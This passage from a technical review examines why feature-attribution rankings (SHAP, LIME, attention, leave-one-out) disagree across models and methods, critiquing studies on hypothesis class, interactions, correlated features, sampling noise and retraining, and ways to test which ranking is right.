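Thackshanaramana B attributes the disagreement to the hypothesis class, the set of functions that a type of model can represent. Further tests support this. Six linear models with different loss functions and penalties had correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with one another, but only 0.39 to 0.47 with trees.

The random forest fits the theory less well. Boosting and random forests belong to the same class because both produce sums of decision trees, yet their mean correlation is 0.60, compared with 0.72 among the three boosting programs. The difference must come from something other than the class, such as how the programs build their trees. It may also come from the scores, because the SHAP software by default explains the log-odds of a boosted model but the probability of a random forest.

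The main comparison has a similar problem. The trees received TreeSHAP and logistic regression received KernelSHAP, so SHAP may have treated absent features differently for the two kinds of model, and may have explained probabilities for one and log-odds for the other. KernelSHAP is also noisy. The noise was small on average, with a variance of 0.007 between runs against 0.145 between models, but the study used 1,000 samples even for the dataset with 856 features, little more than one sample per feature. In that dataset, 61 percent of pairs had a correlation below 0.5, one of the highest rates of disagreement, compared with 12 percent in a dataset of banknotes with four features. Thackshanaramana B attributes the difference to interactions, but the noise could explain some of it.

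#### The smaller gap with LIME

A check with LIME on five datasets gave a mean correlation of 0.658 between trees and 0.580 between trees and logistic regression. This gap of 0.078 is less than a third of the gap with SHAP. Thackshanaramana B attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, which removes some of the difference between a tree and a linear model. This fits what Lai and colleagues found on text.

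The gap may have fallen from 0.261 to 0.078 for two other reasons. LIME followed the same procedure for every model, so differences between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP could not widen the gap. The five datasets also had only 5 to 20 features, and correlations between trees and logistic regression were lower on datasets with many features. Thackshanaramana B does not report the SHAP gap for these five datasets alone, so we cannot tell how much of the drop comes from switching methods.

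#### The test of retraining

To show that random variation in training did not cause the disagreement between models, Thackshanaramana B retrained XGBoost with different seeds on the same training data for each of 20 datasets. The correlation was 1.000 (standard deviation 0.000) between the two XGBoost models and 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana B regards this as the study's central result.

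A correlation of 1.000 on every case suggests that the two XGBoost models were identical. By default, XGBoost builds every tree from all the training cases and features, so changing the seed has no effect. Logistic regression, which also scored 1.000 against itself, has a single best solution that training normally finds whatever the seed. If the models in each pair were identical, these correlations don't show how much explanations vary between models of the same class.

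In the first experiment, which gives a more useful comparison, feature importances from different tree models trained on the same data had a mean correlation of 0.676. A third experiment, which added neural networks, gives another useful comparison.

| Models compared | Mean correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree with tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural with neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
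| Linear with tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural with tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural with linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The explanations of two neural networks agreed only slightly more than those of a linear model and a tree. Thackshanaramana B acknowledges that this does not neatly fit the theory, and suggests that networks with different starting values reach different solutions. For neural networks, then, belonging to the same class is a poor guide to whether two models' explanations will match.

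### What counts as the same prediction

Thackshanaramana B's main claim is that models can make equivalent predictions and still have different explanations, where "equivalent" means only that the models assign a case to the same class. One model might give a loan applicant a 95 percent chance of default because of a past bankruptcy, and another a 55 percent chance because of a low income. Both models would predict default, but SHAP explains the scores, which are far apart. The study also left out the cases in which the models gave different classes, nearly a third of the test set.

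Two models that give the same score for every possible input have the same SHAP values, provided that the analyst uses the same reference and treats absent features in the same way. Logistic regression, for example, can be written as a neural network with no hidden layers, which changes its class but not its SHAP values. The hypothesis class matters because it limits which functions a model can learn, and different functions can have different explanations even where they lead to the same decision.

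The study also includes a theorem that attributes the gap to interactions. If the true relationship contains an interaction, a tree can learn it and a linear model cannot, so their SHAP values differ however much data there is. This is plausible, but the theorem's other claim, that the gap disappears when the features do not interact, is wrong. Suppose the risk of default is high for very young and very old applicants and low for everyone between, whatever their other features. A tree can learn this curve and will give age a high score at both ends, while a linear model can only fit a straight line and may give age a coefficient near zero.

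Disagreement between models can still have serious practical consequences. On the Adult Income data, Thackshanaramana B compared XGBoost and logistic regression on 200 people for whom both models predicted the same income class. XGBoost consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning only in the logistic regression list. But XGBoost may also be relying on sex indirectly, because a relationship value of "husband" or "wife" reveals a person's sex.

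The study reports that the top three features differed for 99.5 percent of these people. Two random sets of three from a dozen features would differ at least as often, so this figure is less striking than the lists. Across 20 datasets, 76.8 percent of pairs differed in at least one of the top three features, but only 8.0 percent had none in common.

### Changing the training data instead

An older study helps gauge how much the choice of model affects the ranking. In *Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, Shin, Aleithan and colleagues (2021) used 22 to 27 features to predict which files in nine Java projects contained bugs. They explained the predictions with LIME and with BreakDown, which accounts for features one at a time and adds up the changes in the prediction. They compared only files that both models flagged as defective.

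For one file, the ten-feature lists from logistic regression and a decision tree had two features in common, fewer than the roughly four expected from random lists. The table gives the average proportion of top-ten features that two models shared.

| Difference between the two models | LIME | BreakDown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data rebalanced between buggy and clean files | 0.606 | 0.713 |
| Logistic regression or another type of model | 0.563 | 0.644 |
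| Training data from different releases of a project | 0.518 | 0.591 |
| Training data from different projects | 0.480 | 0.510 |

Random lists would share 37% to 45% of their features. Changing the type of model reduced the overlap only slightly more than rebalancing the training data did, and less than training on another release of the same software did. Of the five alternatives to logistic regression, a neural network overlapped with it most and a single decision tree least.

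Sampling noise may cause some of the disagreement in the LIME column, and it would lower the agreement in every row. Even so, the comparison suggests that when a team switches to a new type of model and also updates its training data, the new data could change the rankings as much as the new model does, or more.

### A score for agreement across models

Explanations for some cases are much more stable than for others. To identify these cases, Thackshanaramana B proposes the Explanation Reliability Score, R(x). For a case x and k models that give it the same class, it is the average Spearman correlation between their SHAP scores:

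R(x) = [2 / (k(k − 1))] · Σ ρ(φ_i(x), φ_j(x))

The sum runs over every pair of models i and j. If three models have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, R(x) is 0.6. Thackshanaramana B treats values above 0.7 as a sign that the explanation is stable and values below 0.5 as a sign that no single explanation is definitive.

To validate the score R(x), Thackshanaramana B calculated it from four of the five models and checked whether the fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed in 89.2 percent of cases with scores above 0.7 and 34.1 percent of those with scores below 0.5. The score therefore helps predict whether another model will agree, but the study set and tested the thresholds on the same datasets. Three of the five models also used boosting, so the fifth model was often similar to some of the other four.

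R(x) depends on which models are compared. Based on the study's averages, three boosting programs would give a typical R(x) of 0.72, which counts as stable. One tree model, one linear model and one neural network would give about 0.51, near the bottom of the middle range. The thresholds therefore mean little unless the analyst names the models.

The published code calculates the correlation from signed SHAP values, which can hide a disagreement about importance. Suppose one model gives three features scores of +5, −4 and +1, and another gives them +4, −5 and +1. Both models put the features in the same order from highest to lowest, so the rank correlation is 1. If the features are ranked by absolute value instead, the first two swap places between the models, and the correlation is 0.5.

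The study's example is also inconsistent. It lists the weights of five features for each of two models that rate a defendant as high-risk, and gives the correlation between the two sets of weights as 0.30. The correlation calculated from those weights, over the six features named, is about 0.66. At 0.66 the two models would not count as disagreeing, although both the example and the COMPAS case behind it are prominent in the argument.

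### Comparing language models

The question is different for language models because they all use much the same architecture. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open model can help explain a closed one. They compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, all now well behind the best available. Their main test was BoolQ, 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage.

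For each question, the study recorded the log-odds that the model would answer "true" rather than "false". It then removed one sentence at a time from the passage, the question and the instructions, and recorded how far the log-odds changed, which gave each sentence a leave-one-out score. For the five open models that the researchers ran themselves, the study also summed the attention that each sentence received from the position where the model begins its answer. It measured agreement by r², the squared Pearson correlation over all the sentences in all the questions.

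The median r² between two models was 0.451 for leave-one-out scores, or 0.399 among the five open models. The median r² for attention averaged over layers and heads was 0.904. So the open models distributed their attention in almost the same way but depended on different sentences. The pattern was similar on three other sets of questions. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words from the BoolQ questions, agreement on leave-one-out scores fell to 0.168, while agreement on attention was still 0.801.

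Noise in the models' outputs explains almost none of the disagreement. When Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times, the results were consistent enough to allow an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair of models. They also shuffled the leave-one-out scores among sentences with the same role and position, in questions to which the two models had given the same pair of answers. This left an r² of 0.175, mostly because removing the question itself affects every model in a similar way. Among passage sentences alone, shuffling reduced r² from 0.404 to 0.017, so the models' agreement on these sentences reflects their content.

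#### The sign of the leave-one-out score

One model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's leave-one-out scores (r² = 0.002). But attention is never negative, whereas these leave-one-out scores are positive for a sentence that supports "true" and negative for one that supports "false".

That mismatch can remove a correlation completely. Suppose the decisive sentence in each of two questions gets an attention weight of 0.6, and two irrelevant sentences get 0.2 each. If the first answer is "true" and the second "false", the decisive sentences might score +5 and −5, and the others 0. The decisive sentence has the highest weight both times, but the correlation between weights and scores across all six sentences is 0. It becomes 1 if the scores are replaced by their absolute values.

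In an appendix, Chlenski and colleagues measured how well three attention scores from one model predicted another model's leave-one-out scores. The table gives the r² values.

| Attention score | With sign | Without sign | Without sign, passage sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over heads and layers | 0.002 | 0.199 | 0.136 |
| Maximum over heads and layers | 0.002 | 0.118 | 0.121 |
| Rollout | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.022 |

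The sign therefore accounts for much of the headline result. An r² of 0.136 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, which is weak but far from zero. The r² falls to 0.114 after correcting for sentence length. The distance that removing a sentence moved the model's final internal vector was a much better predictor, with an r² of 0.425 with the size of another model's leave-one-out scores on passage sentences.

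These figures also cover only simple ways of combining attention heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' AT2 method, which learns a separate coefficient for each head, might do better.

#### Whether models agree more on answers than on reasons

Models agreed more on the log-odds than on the leave-one-out scores, with a median r² of 0.718 against 0.451. Chlenski and colleagues initially describe this as models agreeing on the answer but not on the reasons, but their breakdown of the questions changes that interpretation.

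| Questions | Log-odds | Leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Over all the questions, the log-odds form two clusters, one for each answer, and for this reason alone the log-odds of two models that usually answer correctly will be highly correlated. Within one cluster, the correlation depends on whether the models are more or less confident about the same questions, and the models agreed less on these log-odds than on the leave-one-out scores.

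The last two rows also bear on Thackshanaramana B's claim about equivalent predictions. Even when two models gave the same correct answer, the log-odds of one accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the other's. These are language models, not tabular ones, but the figures show that a shared answer can reveal little about the underlying scores.

#### When one model can stand in for another

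Agreement differs widely between questions, which the average of 0.451 does not show. Chlenski and colleagues ranked questions by how strongly the answer from Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o depended most on the same sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the rest. In that top third, choosing a sentence at random would produce a match 29 percent of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would produce one 63 percent of the time.

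Ranking the questions by Qwen's confidence did not raise the rate of matching sentences for any of the six closed or hosted models compared with Qwen. A model can assign high confidence to an answer that no single sentence supports, especially when the answer is "false" because the passage never mentions something. Qwen answered "true" to most of the questions in the top third, and the advantage was much weaker for "false" answers.

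The open model was also a poor guide to the closed model's mistakes. In the top third, when another model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, their most important sentences matched only 40 to 49 percent of the time. Auditors often want an explanation because a model has made a mistake, so this limits how useful a substitute can be.

### Why built-in scores agree in one study and differ in another

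Lai and colleagues found that models differed more in their built-in scores than in their post-hoc scores. Chlenski and colleagues found the reverse. Built-in attention scores were nearly the same across their models, but post-hoc leave-one-out scores were much less similar. The results are compatible because the first study compared different kinds of built-in score, while the second compared the same kind in models with similar architectures.

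The burrito review is a small example of this. BERT and the SVM share one word in their built-in lists and three in their LIME lists. BERT and the LSTM, which both use attention weights as their built-in score, share five words in their built-in lists and four in their LIME lists.

Agreement on attention may also reflect the layout of the text more than its meaning. All the models in the second study received their instructions, passage and question in the same order. If every model attends strongly to the question and to the attention sink at the opening, the correlation will be high even if the models treat the sentences of the passage differently. Measuring agreement on the passage sentences alone would test this, but Chlenski and colleagues do not report it.

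Mean attention and rollout were almost unrelated, with a reported r² of at most 0.054, although each was very similar across models (0.904 and 0.861). Two scores that rank the same sentences so differently can't both be good measures of which sentences matter most to the answer, so at least one is consistent across models without measuring importance well.

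## Finding out why two rankings differ

When two scores rank the same sentences as differently as mean attention and rollout do, an analyst needs to know why before relying on either. The table lists the four causes that account for most such differences, starting with the quickest to check. Checking the settings takes minutes, while measuring noise may mean training several models.

| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
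|---|---|---|
| Different outputs, references or features | The two sets of scores add up to different totals | Recompute both with the same settings |
| Interactions | Removing two features together has a different effect from the sum of removing each alone | Remove suspected partners singly and together |
| Correlated features | Two similar features trade places | Compare the total score of the group |
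| Noise | The ranking changes when only the random seed does | Rerun the method, then retrain the model |

Sarpong and Commey propose a similar protocol for local scores. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their references and how they treat absent features, and finally compares each method's scores with those from a longer run of the same method. Only a difference that remains after all three steps counts as a real disagreement. Rerunning a method usually takes little computation, so the analyst can also start with that step.

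Rankings from two types of model may differ because the models have learned different functions. Thackshanaramana B attributes the different functions to interactions that only some types of model can represent.

### Different outputs, references or features

A model's raw score, the probability computed from it and the final decision can each have a different SHAP ranking. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived formulas for models with two independent, normally distributed features. One is the probit model, which converts a score to a probability with the normal curve. Suppose a lender's score is 1 + x1 + x2, and the lender approves anyone whose score is at least zero. Both features average 0, with a standard deviation of 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. For an applicant with x1 = −0.1 and x2 = 0.2, the formulas give these SHAP values:

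| Output explained | x1 | x2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.10 | 0.20 | x2 |
| Probability of approval | 0.12 | 0.09 | x1 |
| Decision (1 = approve) | 0.21 | 0.12 | x1 |

Feature x1 changes both sign and rank. The score is linear, so only x1's distance from its average matters. For the probability, learning x1 also removes uncertainty. A very low x1 would cut the probability sharply, while a very high x1 would raise it less because the probability is already above one half. Learning that x1 is close to average rules out both extremes, which on balance raises the expected probability. This effect is larger for x1 because x1 varies more.

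SHAP values for the decision also jump at the threshold. With two features, each feature's value is 0.5 higher for an applicant who just passes than for a nearly identical applicant who just fails. Global rankings can change too. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rescaled TreeSHAP values from log-odds to probabilities, which changed the order of the most important features.

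The reference can have an equally large effect. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which Integrated Gradients gave most features opposite signs depending on whether the reference was zero or the mean. They consider this a failure only if the researcher does not state the reference or presents the result as the only correct one.

The way an analyst encodes the features can also change their ranking. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that SHAP values change with feature engineering, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* studied the effects of scaling and encoding in simulations. Suppose an applicant's region contributes 10 points to a prediction and income contributes 3. If the analyst stores region as five yes-or-no columns that contribute 2 points each, income ranks first.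 If the analyst adds up the contributions of the five columns before ranking, region ranks first again.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference output, so comparing their totals is a quick check. In the probit example, the totals are 0.10, 0.21 and 0.33, so the three rows cannot all explain the same quantity. Equal totals do not prove that the settings match. The check does not apply to LIME, whose scores need not add up to any particular value.

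### Interactions

Two methods can explain the same output from the same reference and still disagree because they divide interactions differently. Take the function

f = x1·x2 + 0.6·x3

at x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, with a reference of 0 for every feature. The output is 1.6, compared with 0 at the reference.

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one feature to the reference | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
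| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

Feature x3 ranks last by leave-one-out and first by Shapley values because the two methods credit the product x1·x2 differently. The product contributes 1 point, but only when the model has both x1 and x2. Leave-one-out credits each of these two features with the full point, and Shapley values credit each with half. Adding each feature on its own to an empty model gives neither any credit for the product.

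Herbinger and colleagues call these full, partial and pure effects. They proved that when two methods treat absent features the same way, the difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions that involve it. If there are no interactions, the scores are identical.

For the same function, the choice of method can reverse a global ranking. Suppose the three features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Permutation importance with squared error is then 2 for x1 and 0.72 for x3, while the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.32 for x1 and 0.48 for x3. x1 ranks above x3 by permutation importance but below it by SHAP, because permutation importance attributes the full interaction to x1 and SHAP attributes only half.

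An analyst can test for an interaction by removing two features separately and then together. In the example, removing x1 or x2 alone lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, rather than the 2 expected if their effects were additive. Comparing the leave-one-out total with the change in output is quicker but less reliable, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

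#### A simulation with and without interactions

Rajbahadur and colleagues suspected that features were interacting because the built-in rankings in their defect study disagreed even after they had removed correlated features. They measured interactions with Friedman's H-statistic, which compares a model's predictions with the sum of one feature's separate effect and the joint effect of all the others. A value of 0 means the feature does not interact. In each of their 18 datasets, between two and eight features scored at least 0.3, a cut-off they chose because no standard one exists.

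They then simulated 1,500 cases with five useful features and six noise features. The log-odds of a positive outcome were

20·x1 + 10·x2 + 5·x3 + 2.5·x4 + 0.5·x5

All the built-in and post-hoc methods ranked x1, x2 and x3 first, second and third. Rajbahadur and colleagues then added x1·x3 + x2·x3 + x1·x2 to the formula. SHAP and permutation importance still gave identical top-three lists, but the overlap among the models' built-in lists fell from 1 to 0, even for the top feature.

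This result is hard to explain by interactions alone. The useful features have a standard deviation of 1, so the added terms account for only about 0.6 percent of the variance in the log-odds, and x1 still matters far more than any other feature. Even if a single model caused the drop, it should still have ranked x1 first after so small a change. The simulation also can't support Rajbahadur and colleagues' conclusion that interactions don't affect SHAP and permutation importance, because its interactions were too weak to make the two rankings differ. A strong interaction can reverse the order of features between them.

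On the real datasets, Rajbahadur and colleagues tried to reduce interactions by using correlation-based feature selection, which keeps features that are strongly related to the outcome but weakly related to one another. Agreement between built-in and post-hoc top-three lists rose by one category for all five models, from medium to strong for XGBoost, the random forest and the single tree, and from small to moderate for the neural network and penalised logistic regression. Agreement on the top feature rose only for the single tree. The built-in rankings of different models came to agree on the top feature in only four of the 18 datasets.

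Some of the gain in agreement between the top-three lists may be due to chance, because feature selection leaves fewer features to choose from. Two random top-three lists share 0.9 features on average when there are ten to choose from, and 1.8 when there are five. The procedure also selects features by correlation, so it doesn't remove interactions between the features it keeps.

#### Looking for regions where methods agree

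GRANITE, which Herbinger and colleagues introduced in January 2026, keeps all the features and divides the cases instead. It works in four steps:

1. Compute two sets of scores, such as full and pure effects, and measure the average gap between them.
2. Try splitting the cases on each feature, and recompute both sets of scores within each group, using only that group's cases as the reference.
3. Keep the split that reduces the total gap most, and repeat within each group up to a set depth.
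4. Undo any split that made little difference.

In one example, the model contains the term 3·x1·x2, where x2 is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Over all cases, the pure effect of x1 is zero, because its positive and negative effects cancel, while its full effect is 3·x1·x2. If we split the cases by x2, the pure and full effects are both 3·x1 when x2 is 1 and −3·x1 when x2 is −1.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on models that predict hourly bike rentals from ten features. A single split left 26 to 42 percent of the gap between full and pure effects. Three levels of splits, which give at most eight groups, left 3 to 6 percent. For boosted trees, an important split separated working days from other days. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the effect of the hour depends on the kind of day. The working-day feature mattered only through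 such interactions. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for why SHAP ranked the day of the week higher than Ferrere and colleagues' method did.

The groups also had different rankings. No feature mattered much in the early morning. Later in the day, the year mattered most on working days, but temperature mattered more than the year on non-working days. A single global ranking does not show these differences, whichever method produces it.

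Because GRANITE forms its groups to make two methods agree, their agreement is not independent evidence that either is right. Each group also has its own reference, so a score for a working day no longer compares that day with a Sunday. If an effect changes gradually instead of switching between two patterns, GRANITE may need more groups than anyone can interpret.

### Correlated features

Correlated features can make two methods disagree even when the model has no interactions. Suppose the model is f = x1, and the data also contain x2, an exact copy of x1 that the model does not use. Both features have a mean of 0 and equal 1 for the case being explained. As in the earlier example of income and taxable income, marginal SHAP gives all the credit to the feature the model uses (1 for x1 and 0 for x2), while conditional SHAP splits it equally (0.5 each).

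The two features together score 1 under both versions, so comparing group totals can help explain why two rankings differ. If the rankings differ on the members of a correlated group but agree on its total, correlation is the likely cause. Totals of absolute scores can be misleading when members have opposite signs, so the analyst should add up the signed scores for each case before taking absolute values.

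GRANITE can also reduce this kind of disagreement by splitting the cases into groups in which the features are less correlated. On the bike data, 2 to 16 percent of the gap between marginal and conditional scores remained after three levels of splits.

#### Why boosting prefers one copy

The model f = x2 would make the same predictions on these data as f = x1, but its marginal scores would be 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. Both models fit the data equally well, so which one is learned depends on details of the training.

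In boosting, an early split can affect which of two correlated features ranks higher. If x1 and x2 are near-copies, a small difference in the sampled rows may give x1 the larger gain, so the first tree splits on x1. That tree removes some of the signal the two features share, and the next tree fits the remaining errors. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), importance therefore concentrates on an arbitrary part of each correlated group, typically the features the model splits on first. Random forests are less prone to this because each tree trains independently, so different trees can favour different copies.

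*The Attribution Impossibility* derives a formula for the size of this effect in boosting. For two features with correlation ρ, the one that wins the first split should score 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much as the other, or 5.3 times as much when ρ = 0.9. In the paper's XGBoost experiments at that correlation, the ratio of split counts was only 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for trees of depth 6. The formula greatly overstates the imbalance for typical settings, although the direction is right.

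#### What happens when correlated features go

In *The Impact of Correlated Metrics on the Interpretation of Defect Models*, Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Hassan tested how much correlation between features contributes to disagreement between rankings. They used 14 software defect datasets with 15 to 32 features each, and removed features until no pair had a Spearman correlation above 0.7 and no feature could be predicted too well from the others. They then compared nine ways of scoring importance, five for logistic regression and four for random forests.

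Before the correlated features were removed, scores from logistic regression and from a random forest agreed on the top feature in 0 to 43 percent of the datasets, depending on which two scores were compared. Removing those features raised agreement by 15 to 64 percentage points, depending on the pair. Chance explains little of this increase, since halving the number of features from 20 to 10 raises random agreement only from 5 to 10 percent. The models' performance changed by less than 5 percentage points.

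One of the nine methods remained unreliable even after the correlated features were removed. Type-I analysis of variance, the default in R for logistic regression, credits the first feature in the formula with all the variation it can explain, and the second only with what is left. Reordering the features in the formula changed the rank of the top feature on 71 percent of the datasets, and still did so on 43 percent under a stricter correlation limit of 0.5. The Type-II version, which does not depend on the order, gave a stable top feature on every dataset. An analyst who sees two different rankings from the same regression should therefore check whether the columns were in the same order.

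Removing correlated features makes rankings agree without showing which feature matters. If code size and code complexity are correlated and the analyst drops complexity, the ranking can't separate their effects. A high rank for size could then reflect either feature, and a manager who responds by making files shorter may be changing the wrong one.

### One ranking for every retrained model

*The Attribution Impossibility*, from May 2026, proves that no ranking can have three desirable properties when equally good models order the same two features differently. It defines the properties as follows:

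- **Faithful:** if a feature scores higher than another in a model, it also ranks higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

To prove this, suppose one model scores income above debt and another scores debt above income. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for the second model, so it is unfaithful to that model.

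The proof assumes only that two such models exist, and it has been verified in the proof checker Lean. The result nearly restates that assumption, since one fixed order cannot match two opposite ones, but it rules out a technical fix. A single ranking for all retrained models must either include ties, which averaging over models can reveal, or be wrong about some of the models.

Other results in the paper need stronger assumptions. The ratio 1/(1 − ρ²) rests on the assumptions that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits on it and that the split counts follow a particular formula. In the paper's own check, the ratio of SHAP importance to split count varies by about 35 percent for trees with a single split and by 60 to 66 percent for deeper trees. The claim that ranking two correlated features is a coin flip rests on the assumption that the features are interchangeable,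 so that training is equally likely to favour either.

Correlation between two features makes their ranking unstable only if they are also similarly important. In data from Lending Club, an online lender, age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and their order never became unstable.

The paper argues that conditional SHAP also has the problem when two features have equal effects on the outcome. This argument requires at least one model that gives the two features different conditional scores, so it does not cover exact copies, which always tie. The experiments do not show whether the claim holds for other features, because they used the SHAP software's "interventional" setting, which fills in absent features without regard to the known ones and so corresponds to marginal absence. They also leave unclear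 how much two effects must differ for their order to be stable. For a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the flip rate is 48 percent in one set of results and zero in another.

#### How common unstable rankings are

The paper reports how often this happens in practice, based on 20 XGBoost models trained with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. A dataset counted as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10 percent of the models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent among the rest.

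The 68 percent counts datasets with at least one unstable pair of features anywhere in the ranking, even if neither feature mattered much. The paper's introduction describes them as datasets where the most important feature changes, which the survey did not measure. Datasets with many features have many more pairs, so they are more likely to contain an unstable one. The survey does show that a complete ranking of correlated features often changes when the model is retrained, but the top of the ranking could still be stable on many of these datasets.

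The result also depends on random sampling of rows and columns during training. Without it, changing the seed has no effect on XGBoost. Training on different subsets of a breast cancer dataset made the rankings unstable again, so a fixed seed makes a ranking reproducible but not robust to new data.

### Noise from sampling or retraining

Two kinds of noise can change a ranking. Sampling noise comes from the explanation method, for example from the background cases that KernelSHAP uses. Retraining noise comes from the model, and it matters when a second team trains its own model and gets a different ranking. It cannot cause a difference between two methods applied to one saved model, because both methods explain the same function.

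*The Attribution Impossibility* separated variation due to the explainer from variation due to training, using neural networks trained on the breast cancer data. It first ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one network, with a different background sample each time, and then explained 20 separately trained networks. The data have 30 features and therefore 435 feature pairs. The table gives the proportion of these pairs that changed order in more than 10 percent of the runs.

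| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| Background sample of 200 cases | 4% |
| Background sample of 50 cases | 11% |
| Network, retrained with a new seed | 87% |

Retraining mattered far more than sampling here, but this doesn't always hold. In Hwang and colleagues' credit data, rerunning SHAP on the same neural network often changed the top feature, so the two effects need to be compared in each project.

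Averaging importance over different test cases in each run can add to the apparent noise. With XGBoost on the breast cancer data, 162 pairs were unstable when both the seed and the test cases changed between runs, and 102 when only the seed changed. Keeping the test cases fixed therefore helps isolate the effect of retraining.

A few retrained models are enough to estimate roughly how often two features will switch order. The analyst calculates the gap between their scores in each model, then divides the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps. If the gaps are normally distributed, a ratio of 1 means the order will reverse in about 16 percent of models, and a ratio of 2 means about 2 percent. Over 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, this rule was accurate for ratios above 0.5. Below that, it overestimated reversals, predicting them in 40 percent of models when the actual figure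 was 18 percent.

### Is disagreement a defect?

Researchers disagree about what these differences mean. Some think a prediction has only one explanation, so if two methods rank its features differently, at least one has failed. Rajbahadur and colleagues lean toward this view when they treat feature interactions as an obstacle to interpretation and advise removing them from the data where possible. The disagreement matters in practice because a team with two different rankings still has to decide which code to test first.

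The other view is that the methods measure different quantities, so there is no reason to expect the same ranking. Sarpong and Commey support this view with a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that no method can combine linearity, scores that add up to the prediction and a form of faithfulness. Every method therefore lacks at least one of these properties, and different methods lack different ones. This helps explain why rankings disagree, but it does not show that each method measures something a user needs.

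Disagreements caused by different outputs or references fit the second view best, because they disappear once the settings match. Disagreements caused by interactions fit it too. In the example with x1·x2 + 0.6·x3, the answer to which single loss would lower the output most should be x1 or x2, but x3 can reasonably rank first when the 1.6 points are divided among the features, and both rankings are exact. The same holds for marginal and conditional SHAP when features are correlated, since marginal SHAP reflects which columns the model uses, while conditional SHAP reflects what those columns reveal.

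When two rankings differ because of sampling noise, at least one is wrong, since both runs estimate the same quantity. Differences caused by retraining, including boosting's arbitrary choice between correlated features, are harder to classify as errors, because each ranking may be right about its own model. A borrower who wants to know how the lender's model treated the application therefore has no reason to object, but a scientist who reports that one of two tumour measurements matters more has a problem, because the next model may reverse their order.

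Analysts can misuse the second view to excuse every disagreement, but they can also test it. If two methods explain the same output with the same reference, the same treatment of absent features and the same rule for dividing interactions, any remaining difference should shrink as analysts draw more samples. If it does not, at least one method is not measuring what its user thinks. For example, LIME's binning can give every feature of a linear model a score near zero, and more samples will not correct this.

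## Testing which ranking is right

If two rankings still differ when their settings match, a third method that agrees with one of them doesn't show which is right, because the two that agree may share an error. Suppose an analyst has four explanations of a prediction, and three of them contain the same error. Those three are at a distance of 1 from one another and 5 from the correct one. The correct explanation is then 5 away from the others on average, and each faulty one is only about 2.3 away, so an analyst who chooses the explanation with the lowest average distance will choose a faulty one. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, describe this weakness in a measure that scores each explanation by its average distance from the others. With only two explanations, the measure gives both the same score, so it can't be used to choose between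 them.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because a sound method should disagree with a poor one. A low correlation between SHAP and LIME counts against SHAP only if LIME is right. This is why Neely and colleagues preferred diagnostic tests, which check a ranking against evidence other than another method's ranking, such as how the model's output changes when features are removed.

### Models whose contributions are known

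The simplest test uses a model whose workings are plain. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) trained logistic regression and naive Bayes models on 20 tabular datasets. Logistic regression computes the log-odds by adding up one term per feature, the coefficient times the feature's value. They took these terms as the true scores. They explained the same log-odds with KernelSHAP, LIME and a local permutation score, which is the average change in one prediction when a feature takes values from other cases. They measured each method's accuracy as the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the features and the true ranking, with features ranked by the absolute size of their scores.

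SHAP's average correlation for logistic regression varied widely between datasets. With standardised numeric features, it ranged from 0.898 on a dataset of banknotes to −0.301 on one of travel insurance. With robust scaling, which subtracts the median and divides by the range of the middle half of the data, it ranged from 0.985 on diabetes data to −0.153 on the insurance data. The table gives the averages over all 20 datasets.

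| Scaling | Value that becomes zero | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | mean | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Robust | median | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
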